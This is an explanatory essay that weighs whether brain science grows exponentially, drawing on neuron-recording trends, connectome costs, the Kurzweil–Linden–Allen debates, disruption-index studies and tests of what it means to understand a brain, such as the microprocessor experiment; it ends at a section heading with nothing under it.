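Microscopes can now record more neurons at once than electrodes can. In 2013 a team filmed about 80 per cent of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain. Borthwick's *One Million Brain Cells and Counting* reports that in early 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's group at Rockefeller University recorded more than a million neurons across a mouse's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons there. Going from 80,000 to a million in eight years means doubling about every 2.2 years. The reanalysis that tested for acceleration gave a doubling time of slightly less than two years for imaging, but its author warned that this estimate could change greatly as more data came in.

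The record has barely risen since then. In autumn 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still put the most neurons anyone had recorded in a mouse at about a million. If the record had kept doubling every two years, it would have been close to 5 million by then.

Filming a neuron also yields less information than recording it with an electrode. The usual glowing proteins respond to calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires. Because both the calcium and the protein change slowly, Urai and colleagues call the method only a coarse proxy for when and how often a neuron fires. An electrode takes thousands of measurements a second, while *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a 2022 review, reports that the million-neuron method takes about two a second from each neuron.

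That slower sampling rate lengthens the estimated wait for a full human recording. With a million neurons sampled 20 times a second, Schons's figures gave a doubling time of 2.8 years and a wait of 55 years. At two samples a second, the gain since the 1980s falls from 20,000-fold to 2,000-fold, the doubling time rises to 3.6 years, and the wait rises to 84 years. Progress since 2008 looks faster, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data recorded per second, counting both neuron numbers and sampling rates, has grown about a hundredfold since then, or doubled about every 2.6 years.

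Voltage imaging may eventually remove the trade-off. Its indicators respond directly to a neuron's voltage and can show single spikes. The number of neurons it can image has grown from hundreds to tens of thousands since 2008.

### How long until researchers record a whole brain?

If Stevenson and Kording's trend continues, it will take most of a century to record every neuron in a mouse brain at once. This estimate starts from 10,000 neurons, which is generous, since electrode recordings have reached only several thousand. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 7,000 times the starting figure, so the number recorded would have to double 12.8 times. A human has 8.6 million times the starting figure, which would take 23 doublings.

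| Starting point | Doubling time | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 neurons, electrodes | 7.4 years | 95 years | 170 years |
| 10,000 neurons, electrodes | 3.6 years | 46 years | 83 years |
| 1 million neurons, filmed | 7.4 years | 45 years | 121 years |
| 1 million neurons, filmed | 2 years | 12 years | 33 years |

Starting from a million filmed neurons instead of 10,000 removes fewer than seven doublings. At Stevenson's updated doubling time of six years, recording a whole human brain would still be 98 years away.

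Only the last row puts a complete human recording within a few decades, and it assumes a growth rate that imaging has not sustained since 2021. The second row assumes a constant doubling time of 3.6 years, so its estimate may be too pessimistic if electrode recording really is accelerating. But even the accelerating curve reaches only a million neurons by 2045.

The error that Stevenson and Kording reported, 0.4 years either way per doubling, makes the forecast look much more certain than it is. Over 23 doublings, it moves the forecast date by only nine years in either direction. Replacing their straight line with the accelerating curve brings the date forward by 87 years, even though both fits use many of the same experiments.

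### Physical limits on recording

Exponential growth in recording also requires room for the instruments. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) asked what it would take to measure every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second, the rate needed to catch the fastest bursts of spikes. Even if each reading were a single yes or no, this would produce about 75 billion bits a second.

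They set two limits to protect the animal. The equipment may displace no more than 1 per cent of the brain's volume, which they admitted was a guess, and may warm the brain by no more than 2 degrees Celsius. They calculated from the rate at which blood carries heat away that a mouse brain can absorb about 40 milliwatts of extra heat, compared with the about 15 milliwatts it runs on.

For electrodes, the problem is distance. The voltage from a spike falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 28 micrometres. If the signal right beside a neuron is 100 times as strong as the background noise, an electrode can detect that neuron from as far away as

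**28 µm × ln(100) ≈ 130 µm**

To put every neuron within that range of an electrode, a researcher could divide the brain into cubes 150 micrometres wide and put one electrode in the middle of each. A mouse brain would need about 130,000 electrodes. Better electrodes would reduce the number, but the range grows with the logarithm of the signal quality, so a signal ten times cleaner extends it only to about 190 micrometres.

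Each of those 130,000 electrodes would pick up some 800 neurons at once, and software would have to work out which neuron produced which spike. Marblestone and colleagues treated the electrode as a communication channel and calculated how much information it can carry. They concluded that 800 neurons are probably too many to tell apart and that the practical limit is roughly 100, which would require 750,000 electrodes. The best software of the time could separate perhaps ten neurons per electrode, so an experiment using it would have needed 7.5 million. A 2025 review, *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, still uses 100 neurons per electrode as the theoretical upper limit. At that limit, a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with some 92,000 neurons, needs 920 electrodes.

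A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the ideal spacing, a living person's brain would need about 370 million implanted electrodes.

Recording with light needs no wires, but brain tissue scatters visible light within 25 to 200 micrometres, and a mouse brain is several millimetres across. Two-photon microscopes reach deeper by using intense pulses of infrared light. Unless someone develops much more sensitive indicators, though, lighting up every neuron in every frame would overheat the brain in all but very short experiments. Implanting tiny recorders throughout the brain would avoid the scattering, but their electronics would have to use 100 to 1,000 times less power than the chips of 2013.

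The paper presents these numbers as first approximations and suggests ways around several of them, such as placing light detectors inside the tissue. A more unusual option is a molecular ticker tape. An enzyme inside each neuron would copy a known strand of DNA and make more mistakes when the neuron was active, so researchers could later read the neuron's past activity from the errors. The idea seems to fall within physical limits, but nobody had demonstrated it in neurons by 2013. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, thought molecular biology might advance even faster than computer chips had.

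More recent work also leaves open the use of electrodes. *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites a theoretical analysis in which arrays of advanced probes could someday record most of the neurons in the cortex, and potentially a large fraction of a rodent's or primate's brain. So physics does not seem to forbid a nearly complete recording, but it does make it unlikely that anyone will achieve one just by adding more of the same probes and microscopes.

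### Maps

Wiring maps have improved enormously, but in too few steps for a doubling time to mean much. British researchers published a wiring map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 (The New York Times, 2025). Urai and colleagues wrote in March 2021 that nobody had yet finished tracing an entire fly brain. FlyWire published a map of one in 2024, and a map of the male fly has since surpassed it.

Complete maps of adult brains grew from the worm's 302 neurons to FlyWire's 139,255 in 38 years, which is 8.9 doublings, or one every 4.3 years. At that rate, a map of a whole mouse brain would arrive about 37 years after the male fly's, and a map of a human brain about 81 years after it. But this rate is based on only two animals, and the growth was not steady. The largest complete map was no bigger in 2020 than in 1986, then grew more than 400-fold between 2021 and 2024.

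Whole-brain maps also grow in jumps, because few widely studied animals have brains between a fly's and a mouse's in size. The zebrafish larva doesn't fill the gap, since it has about as many neurons as a fly. Partial maps grow more smoothly but are harder to compare. For instance, the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains only some of each large neuron's branches.

Cost per neuron is a better measure of the underlying progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100. The cost therefore fell 165-fold in roughly 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years, partly because electron microscopes got faster and AI software that traces neurons left less for people to correct.

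The zebrafish price is not yet final because proofreading isn't finished, and it doesn't apply to mammals, whose neurons can take far longer to proofread. The American government's project to map the cubic millimetre of mouse brain began in 2016 with $100 million. Mouse cortex has about 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so that is more than $1,000 per neuron. The money also paid for the activity recordings and new methods, so tracing alone cost less, but the proofreading is still far from complete. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion.

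### Steady growth and jumps

| What people count | Period | Doubling time | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in all sciences | Since 1952 | 14 years | Steady |
| Brain papers | 1991–2020 | About 12 years | Fairly steady, slower once the brain's share levelled off |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | Since the 1950s | 3.6 to 7.4 years | Steady, possibly accelerating |
| Neurons filmed at once | 2013–2021 | About 2 years | A few jumps, then little change |
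| Neurons in the largest complete map | 1986–2024 | 4.3 years | A few jumps |
| Mapped neurons per dollar | 1986–2025 | 5.3 years | Only two points, from different animals |

The number of papers grows steadily because millions of scientists write them and no single invention changes the total much. Electrode records depend on far fewer people, but researchers have broken them so many times over seven decades, with wires, then arrays, then silicon probes, that the individual jumps form a roughly steady trend. This makes the electrode series the best evidence for exponential growth in brain data, but even the fastest estimate of its growth is much slower than Kurzweil's forecast requires.

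For filmed neurons and complete maps, when the next big technique arrives matters more than the average growth rate. One candidate for mapping is expansion microscopy. Researchers infuse preserved tissue with a gel and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Giving each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode would also let software match broken pieces of the same cell and remove much of the proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could make mammalian maps much cheaper. If it works, the cost per neuron could fall faster in a few years than it did in the previous two decades. Otherwise, the largest complete map may remain that of a fly for some time.

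## Does understanding grow as fast as papers and data?

Understanding probably grows more slowly than papers and data, judging by the few attempts to measure scientific progress. But most of those attempts cover science as a whole, and they count words, citations or money because understanding has no agreed unit. Much of the dispute about the brain therefore rests on examples and analogies.

### Linden: exponential data, linear insight

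In his 2011 essay *The Singularity is Far*, Linden agrees with Kurzweil that microscopes, scanners and sequencing machines improve exponentially, that the mind resides entirely in the brain, and that researchers will eventually explain it. But he argues that Kurzweil is "conflating biological data collection with biological insight", and that insight grows only linearly.

Linden's first example is the human genome. Sequencing became exponentially faster and cheaper, and biologists learned that duplicated genes are more common than they had thought. They also learned that humans have fewer genes than expected but regulate them in more complicated ways. Yet nobody could tell from the finished sequence what makes humans unique or how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. Linden thinks more highly of the discovery that cells can silence genes by attaching chemical tags to their DNA, and he credits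 such advances to slow, small-scale work.

Linden's second example is the Allen Brain Atlas, a huge set of microscope images showing where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. He calls it a wonderful tool that has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

He also doubted that nanobots would supply their share of the data on time. A robot seven micrometres wide would have to get through tightly packed tissue, which he compared to driving a Volkswagen Beetle through a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables in every gap.

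The genome and the atlas show that a large data set doesn't bring insight straight away, but this doesn't establish Linden's claim that understanding grows linearly. If insight followed data by 20 years, it would still grow exponentially. Linden also doesn't say how many insights there have been or when they came, and a handful of breakthroughs over a few decades fits a straight line about as well as the early part of an exponential curve.

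He would be right if each new insight required a fixed multiple of the data behind the last one. If the multiple is ten, then

**insight = log10(data)**

and exponential growth in data produces insight at a steady pace. At Stevenson and Kording's doubling time of 7.4 years, the number of neurons recorded at once grows tenfold in about 25 years, so neuroscientists would gain one insight from it every 25 years. To test this, someone would have to list the field's main insights, date them, and check how much data each one needed. Linden offers no such list, and the epigenetic discoveries he admires most count against a strict link of this kind, since by his own account they did not depend on huge data sets.

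### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar objection in the same year with his colleague Mark Greaves. Allen was no enemy of large data sets, since he had founded the institute that produced the brain atlas. Their article in MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI by 2045 needs new software as well as faster computers, and the software depends on a deep understanding of human thought.
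2. To gain that understanding in time, brain science would have to speed up enormously.
3. Discovery doesn't speed up on schedule. Long stretches of laboratory work alternate with insights that nobody can predict, and sometimes a new theory makes researchers reopen questions they had thought settled.
4. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it.
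5. Each advance therefore makes the next one harder.

Allen and Greaves called this last effect the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Their examples of irregular discovery included long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after heavy use. Its discovery changed how neuroscientists thought about memory.

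*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, identifies the weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument. They describe progress as slow and the remaining distance as long, but without saying how slow or how long, they can't rule out reaching the goal by 2045. AI Impacts concluded that settling the question would take comparable measures of progress, which Allen and Greaves did not provide.

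Allen and Greaves wrongly expected the same brake to slow AI research. Language models now do much of what Allen and Greaves thought would require a deep science of cognition. The models' success is weaker evidence against a brake on brain science, because engineers built them without first working out how people think.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long extracts from both sides, includes his answer to the point about irregular discovery. He argued that single research projects are unpredictable but overall progress is smooth, just as a gas follows precise laws even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He added that when one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to find a successor grows.

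But the smooth trends he had in mind, in "price-performance and capacity", are trends in tools, and Linden had already accepted those trends.

Kurzweil had a better answer to the complexity brake itself. Allen and Greaves had treated every circuit in the brain as different, which he thought impossible because the genome is far too small to specify each one separately. He argued that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come mostly from repeated patterns, including perhaps a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex, and that researchers who had worked out the pattern could ignore much of the variation. He conceded that experience adds a great deal of information, which matters to anyone who wants to copy a particular person. The blogger who reprinted the exchange, and mostly sided with Allen, warned against judging the rest of the brain by the cerebellum, a region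 at the back whose wiring is unusually regular.

### When discoveries raise the threshold

In the formula for Loeb's receding threshold, the threshold rises at a fixed rate, regardless of how fast research moves. Under the complexity brake, each discovery raises the threshold, so faster research makes it rise faster. If the threshold doubles whenever knowledge doubles, knowledge never reaches it, however much research speeds up.

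Kurzweil's redundancy argument amounts to saying that the threshold has a ceiling. Suppose that knowledge doubles every seven years and must grow a thousandfold to reach the threshold. If discoveries can raise the threshold by at most another factor of a thousand, the wait cannot exceed 140 years. The threshold for copying a brain must have a ceiling, though possibly a very high one, because a brain has a finite number of parts. Allen and Greaves were talking about understanding the brain, and it is much harder to say what would stop those questions from multiplying.

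### Did dendrites raise the threshold?

Neurons receive most of their signals on branches called dendrites. A dendrite can produce its own spike, a local pulse that may or may not make the whole neuron fire, though modellers long treated dendrites as passive cables. Tim Dettmers, the critic who assumed in 2015 that knowledge of neuroscience doubles every year, wrote that researchers had only recently developed techniques precise enough to show how much these spikes matter. They have to attach a microscopic clamp to a living dendrite, which only a few teams in the world could do. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small artificial neural network with two layers.

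Kurzweil had counted only synapses and the firing of whole neurons. Dettmers added the dendrites and multiplied:

**86 billion neurons × 200 steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (250 branches × 5) ≈ 10^21 operations a second**

The two fives are the five most recent time steps, which Dettmers counted for each synapse and again for each branch because a signal's effect persists. His total is 100,000 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 for matching human intelligence. If computing power keeps doubling every sixteen months, that difference adds about 22 years to the wait. His conclusion that no singularity is likely this century therefore also depends on his view that computers are close to their physical limits.

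In 2021 another writer, who liked the essay but disputed its estimate, went through the product term by term. Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every pair, even though most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could process each synapse once, add up the effects on each branch, and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 calculations instead of 2.5 million. It also doesn't need to go back over five past steps for both synapses and branches, because it can store the neuron's current state and update it. This reduces the total by up to another factor of 25. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, which removes roughly another factor of ten. Together, these changes cut the total about 50,000-fold, to some 2 × 10^16. The writer offered this only as a case against 10^21 and did not propose another estimate.

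Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that doing what the brain does plausibly takes 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Kurzweil's 2005 figure lies within that range, so the discovery of dendritic spikes may hardly have changed the estimate of how much computing power is needed.

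It may have changed how much data is needed. To copy a neuron branch by branch, a modeller has to find out what each branch does, and the 500-fold difference between Schons's simple and detailed model neurons suggests how much extra measurement that could take. So the same finding can support Kurzweil if the goal is a machine with human abilities, and Allen and Greaves if the goal is a faithful copy.

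### Counting concepts

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) tried to measure the growth of ideas across whole sciences. She used the titles of about 20 million articles, 19.6 million of them in biomedicine and the rest in physics and astronomy. Her software broke each title into phrases of up to three words and counted the distinct phrases. "Mass-energy equivalence", for example, counts separately from "mass" and "energy". Because more text contains more distinct phrases, she compared equal samples of 10,000 phrases, each from about 3,000 articles. A sample with more distinct phrases covers a wider range of ideas.

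She found that a science did not necessarily broaden in the periods when its output of papers grew. Papers by large teams also covered significantly less ground than the same number of papers by small teams, which is relevant to neuroscience because large teams increasingly do its mapping. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) checked the idea in computational linguistics, where the number of papers grew exponentially while the number of distinct concepts per sample rose more slowly.

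These results are good evidence against using the number of papers to measure ideas. They can't show whether ideas grow linearly or exponentially, because a sample of 10,000 phrases can contain at most 10,000 different ones, so the measure would level off even if the number of ideas kept growing. Milojević does not equate a variety of concepts with knowledge. A field could generate new terms for years without explaining anything, and a good theory might reduce the number of terms the field needs.

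### The rising cost of progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has halved every 13 years, according to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the growth rate steady.

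The economist Benjamin Jones, whose work that paper discusses, attributes the decline to the success of science. The more people know, the more each newcomer has to learn before adding anything. This is close to the complexity brake, but quantified. However, the chip example shows that a brake need not end exponential growth. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades because companies hired more and more people to work on it.

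Funding for neuroscience has also grown. *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), a special report by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, puts neuroscience funding from America's National Institutes of Health at $4.2 billion in 2008 and $10.5 billion in 2024, a doubling about every 12 years. If research productivity in neuroscience fell at the economy-wide rate, that growth would be roughly enough to maintain steady exponential progress. But Bloom and his colleagues adjust spending for the rising wages of skilled workers, and by that measure research effort grew more slowly than the budget.

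Nobody has established that the 13-year figure applies to the brain, and it may not be reliable even for the economy. It assumes that the researchers being counted drive the growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds no support for that assumption in the paper or its data, and makes a similar criticism of the paper's results for particular industries.

### Papers that replace what came before

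A third approach looks at whether new papers displace old ones. If later authors cite a paper and ignore the work it cites, the paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably built on it. The disruption index turns this into a number between −1 and 1:

**disruption = (papers citing only it − papers citing both it and its references) ÷ (all papers citing it, its references or both)**

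Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4.

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and found that the share of disruptive papers fell from about 49 to 13 per cent as fields grew. New papers in large fields were also less likely to attract attention. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field, describes the same problem in immunology, with a flood of information and accepted ideas that have become harder to challenge. Brain research is a very large field, with about 160,000 papers a year.

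Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) then reported in *Nature* that average disruptiveness had fallen across 45 million papers published between 1945 and 2010. Many other data sets show the same decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which found a decline. In one study of 50.9 million papers, the average index fell from 0.134 in 1945 to 0.001 in 2016.

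The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same, a less well-known part of the result that matters more for Linden's claim. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of other papers grew. The cumulative number of breakthroughs therefore grew linearly, while the total number of papers doubled about every 14 years. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what Linden described, but it assumes that a breakthrough in 2010 explained no more than one in 1950.

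The index has serious critics. Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed to papers for which the database lists no references. Such a paper gets the top score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no one can be recorded as also citing its references. If these records are mostly old, the past looks more disruptive than it was. Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). According to Wu and colleagues, Park's team still found a decline using the critics' data and model, and it was as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. Petersen and colleagues (2025) analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after adjustments, the trend was "at the level of noise". Wu and colleagues object that the steepest fall came before 1990. If so, the index is little help in judging whether science has been slowing down recently.

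*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the index classifies papers by how others cite them, not by their content, and scientists cite for many reasons. Some of the 105 studies don't use citations, but they cover patents, cars, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints, so they provide little evidence about brain research. Park, Leahey and Funk are also three of the inventory's five authors, and many of its studies apply similar indices to overlapping databases.

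Some fields are exceptions to this trend. Papers on AI became steadily less disruptive from 1950 to 2014, then more disruptive once deep learning became widespread. Fetal surgery, a young field, has also become more disruptive. A new method can apparently reverse the trend, as Kurzweil would expect, though the reversal in AI came after more than half a century.

None of this research looks at neuroscience separately, and the closest results are for biology and medicine. One study of 8.7 million biomedical papers found a decline between 1950 and 2021, both on average and among the top 5 per cent. Another, on the life sciences, found a steep fall from 1930 to 1950, decades near zero from about 1970, and modest growth since 2000. Wu and colleagues' list of medical specialties with their own case studies ranges from radiology to pharmacy but does not include brain science.

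### What neuroscientists have measured about their own field

The Transmitter asked neuroscientists whether their field is still coherent. About half thought it was becoming more fragmented, citing the volume of research and increasing specialisation, and about a quarter thought it was becoming much more interconnected. The site also mapped research topics over five decades from nearly 350,000 abstracts. The survey is consistent with the burden of knowledge that Jones describes, but it records opinions. The map shows what researchers worked on but not how much they explained.

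*Project*, a 2022 proposal for a quantitative study of progress in neuroscience, called for a list of what people would still have to find out to reproduce a brain's abilities, from how proteins fold to how neurons branch and change with experience. For each item, experts would estimate how much data is needed, how accurate it must be, and how fast its cost is falling. These estimates would give the forecasting formula a threshold with units. The author warned that advances often come in jumps and in combinations that such lists miss. The item closest to understanding, the brain's design principles (what all its machinery is for), was too open-ended for a fact sheet of such estimates.

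A simpler test is to compare neuroscientists' predictions with what happened. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) does this for a book of essays from November 2014, many by people who planned or ran the big projects of the following decade. The Allen Institute promised to catalogue the brain's cells by genes, shape and electrical behaviour, map their connections and record their responses. It did so, and anyone can download the data. Predictions about new instruments for recording and mapping also held up well, although some instruments used a different method from the one proposed.

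Other hopes have been less fully met. The Human Brain Project did not deliver the large-scale simulation it promised, turning discoveries into treatments is still hard, and most data analysis tools have changed little. The book's afterword, written as a report from a time traveller, correctly predicted a backlash against the simulations but placed it in the 2020s. The backlash came earlier, and the project had removed its leader by 2015.

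Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it usually succeeds. Most of the plans that succeeded were for collecting data or building tools, which is the pattern Linden described in 2011. Part of the reason is that an institute can plan and budget for collecting data on a million cells, but not for coming up with a new idea. Mineault also concludes that people in the field are very bad at predicting exponential technology, a warning that applies to sceptics as much as to Kurzweil.

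Researchers are building foundation models, large AI systems trained on a broad range of data, that predict how brains respond. The models' accuracy can be plotted by year, like the number of recorded neurons, and may now provide a way to measure understanding. But The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether these models will help them understand how brains work. Those who doubt it would not accept rising accuracy as a measure of understanding.

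## What would count as understanding a brain?

Neuroscientists can't settle whether a predictive model amounts to understanding, because they seldom say what they want to be able to do once they understand a brain. Lindsay argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) that most of them are looking for a simplified account of how a group of neurons processes information.

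Until somebody defines what counts as understanding a brain, nobody can put a number on the threshold in the forecasting formula. Two neuroscientists who agree on what people know today, and on a doubling time of seven years, will give dates 70 years apart if one demands a thousand times as much knowledge as the other. A third might be satisfied only when no questions remain, which may never happen.

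### Marr's three levels

The best-known definition comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires explaining it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The first level is what the machine computes, and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from four rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow, which together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't affect the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price.

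The second level is the procedure. The register might represent prices as decimal numbers and add them from the rightmost digit, carrying as it goes, or it might use binary numbers. The third level is the hardware, such as cogs or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with very different hardware.

A technician could list every part of the register without realising that it adds up prices. A connectome mostly describes this third level, and Marr thought that studying perception through neurons alone was like studying bird flight through feathers alone. The levels also help to distinguish two goals of replication. An engineer who wants a machine with a brain's abilities has to get the first level right but is free to choose the other two. Someone who copies a brain hopes that reproducing enough of the hardware will also reproduce the procedure.

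In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) doubts that the levels can be neatly separated in a brain. If the connections between neurons do the computing, nobody can study the procedure separately from the hardware. The number of levels also seems arbitrary to him. Marr listed four in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio later proposed seven.

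Pillow's other complaint is that Marr told researchers to start at the top. This has worked for simple problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound by comparing its arrival times at the two ears, decades before anyone found such a circuit in an owl. The approach worked badly for recognising objects, where programs that learn from huge numbers of examples later outperformed Marr's methods.

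Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) had earlier defended the scheme in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, arguing that each level explains something the others leave out. Both sides could be right, since people may need three kinds of explanation even if they can't find them separately. In that case, understanding a brain requires a lot of detailed biology, more than Marr's scheme suggests.

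### Is building a brain the test?

Many neuroscientists prefer a practical test. For *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, Cashin-Garbutt (2022) put that question to nine of them. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Centre for the Unknown said the "litmus test" is whether we can build a brain. He did not insist on an exact replica, since a built brain might reproduce much of the behaviour without much of the biology.

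Zahid Padamsey of the University of Edinburgh imagined a supercomputer that simulates every atom in a brain. It would predict what the brain does, he said, "but we wouldn't understand anything", because the model would have far too many parameters. For him, understanding means using as few parameters as possible to predict how a brain will react.

Paton and Padamsey mean different things by building a brain. Building one from a theory tests the theory, while copying one from scans tests only whether the scans were good enough. Ehud Ahissar of the Weizmann Institute described building from a theory in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), which asked 12 researchers a similar question. Like Schons, he quoted Feynman, and he added that when a machine built on a theory fails, the theory needs fixing.

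Even a successful machine may reveal little about the brain if it works differently, as language models do. In the same survey, Dileep George, an AI researcher at DeepMind, therefore said that understanding the brain would require building a system with human flexibility and common sense, and then matching it in detail to the brain's circuits. Arjun Bharioke, who works in Basel, wanted to be able to look at a circuit and predict what a particular neuron in it will do. He thought neuroscientists don't yet have general rules even for guessing this.

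Other researchers set the threshold much lower or put it out of reach. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics would accept a coarse model that helps psychiatrists predict and treat illness, and he hopes researchers will understand enough to begin doing so in the medium term. Botond Roska, also in Basel, expects that researchers will never finish, because after explaining every cell they would have to explain every gene and protein. Ben Hayden of the University of Minnesota told Cashin-Garbutt that if treatments work, it doesn't really matter whether anyone understands the brain.

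### The broken radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik used repair as his test of understanding. He studied how cells kill themselves, a subject on which scientists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year. A colleague had warned him that fields like his reach a stage where people learn more facts but understand less. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined what his colleagues would do with a broken transistor radio.

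In Yuri Lazebnik's thought experiment, biologists trying to fix a broken radio would buy many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see when the music stopped. They might well find a burnt-out part this way. But if several adjustable parts were set wrongly, neither their appearance nor their connections would show it. A repairman could fix the radio because he can read a circuit diagram, which gives the key values of each part in a standard notation. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because the diagram was missing.

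In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) told a similar story in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She learns that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but not how the computer works. Both stories were thought experiments, so a sceptic could say that real scientists would do better.

### Three games on a fully mapped chip

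In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what neuroscientists could learn from a complete recording of a processor's activity. Kording had earlier helped measure how fast neural recordings were growing. The two chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

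Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They also knew what a good explanation of the chip looks like, because universities teach it to computer science students. In that explanation, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for instance by sending numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that adds them. A useful method would have helped them reach that description.

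They first used software to sort some of the transistors into types by their connections, as neuroscientists do with neurons. Several types matched real jobs, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But these transistors are all physically the same type, and the groups did not reveal how the processor works.

Next they forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. About 45 per cent of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, and some of these happened to matter for starting only one game. A neuroscientist who got the same result in an animal might wrongly conclude that some neurons were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

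Neuroscientists also study what makes a neuron fire. Jonas and Kording did the same for transistors, measuring how often each one switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel. The activity of a few transistors followed brightness closely, but none of the five they presented had a direct role in setting it. Their activity and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

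Two further analyses gave results that resembled brain data. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, although larger groups were clearly coordinated. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms. Neuroscientists often take such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate, but in the chip they are only a by-product of its calculations.

To trace the flow of information, they tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped predict later activity in another, a method called Granger causality. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they wrongly found communication between two halves of the decoder, which work independently.

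Finally, they condensed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. One pattern tracked the processor's clock, and another tracked its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

More data could not have helped these methods, because Jonas and Kording already had complete data on the chip. They thought better experiments and theories might have helped. If they had made the chip repeat a single operation, they would have learned more by removing transistors, and if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. The chip could be understood, but the standard methods were a poor way to understand it.

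The experiment also shows that a system can be copied without being understood. Engineers already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the wiring map was enough to build a working copy. Jonas and Kording had that copy from the start and still couldn't explain it with neuroscience's methods. Copying a brain will be much harder, because neurons are noisier and far more complicated than transistors, and nobody can yet infer a neuron's responses from a wiring map.

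### Is a brain too different from a chip?

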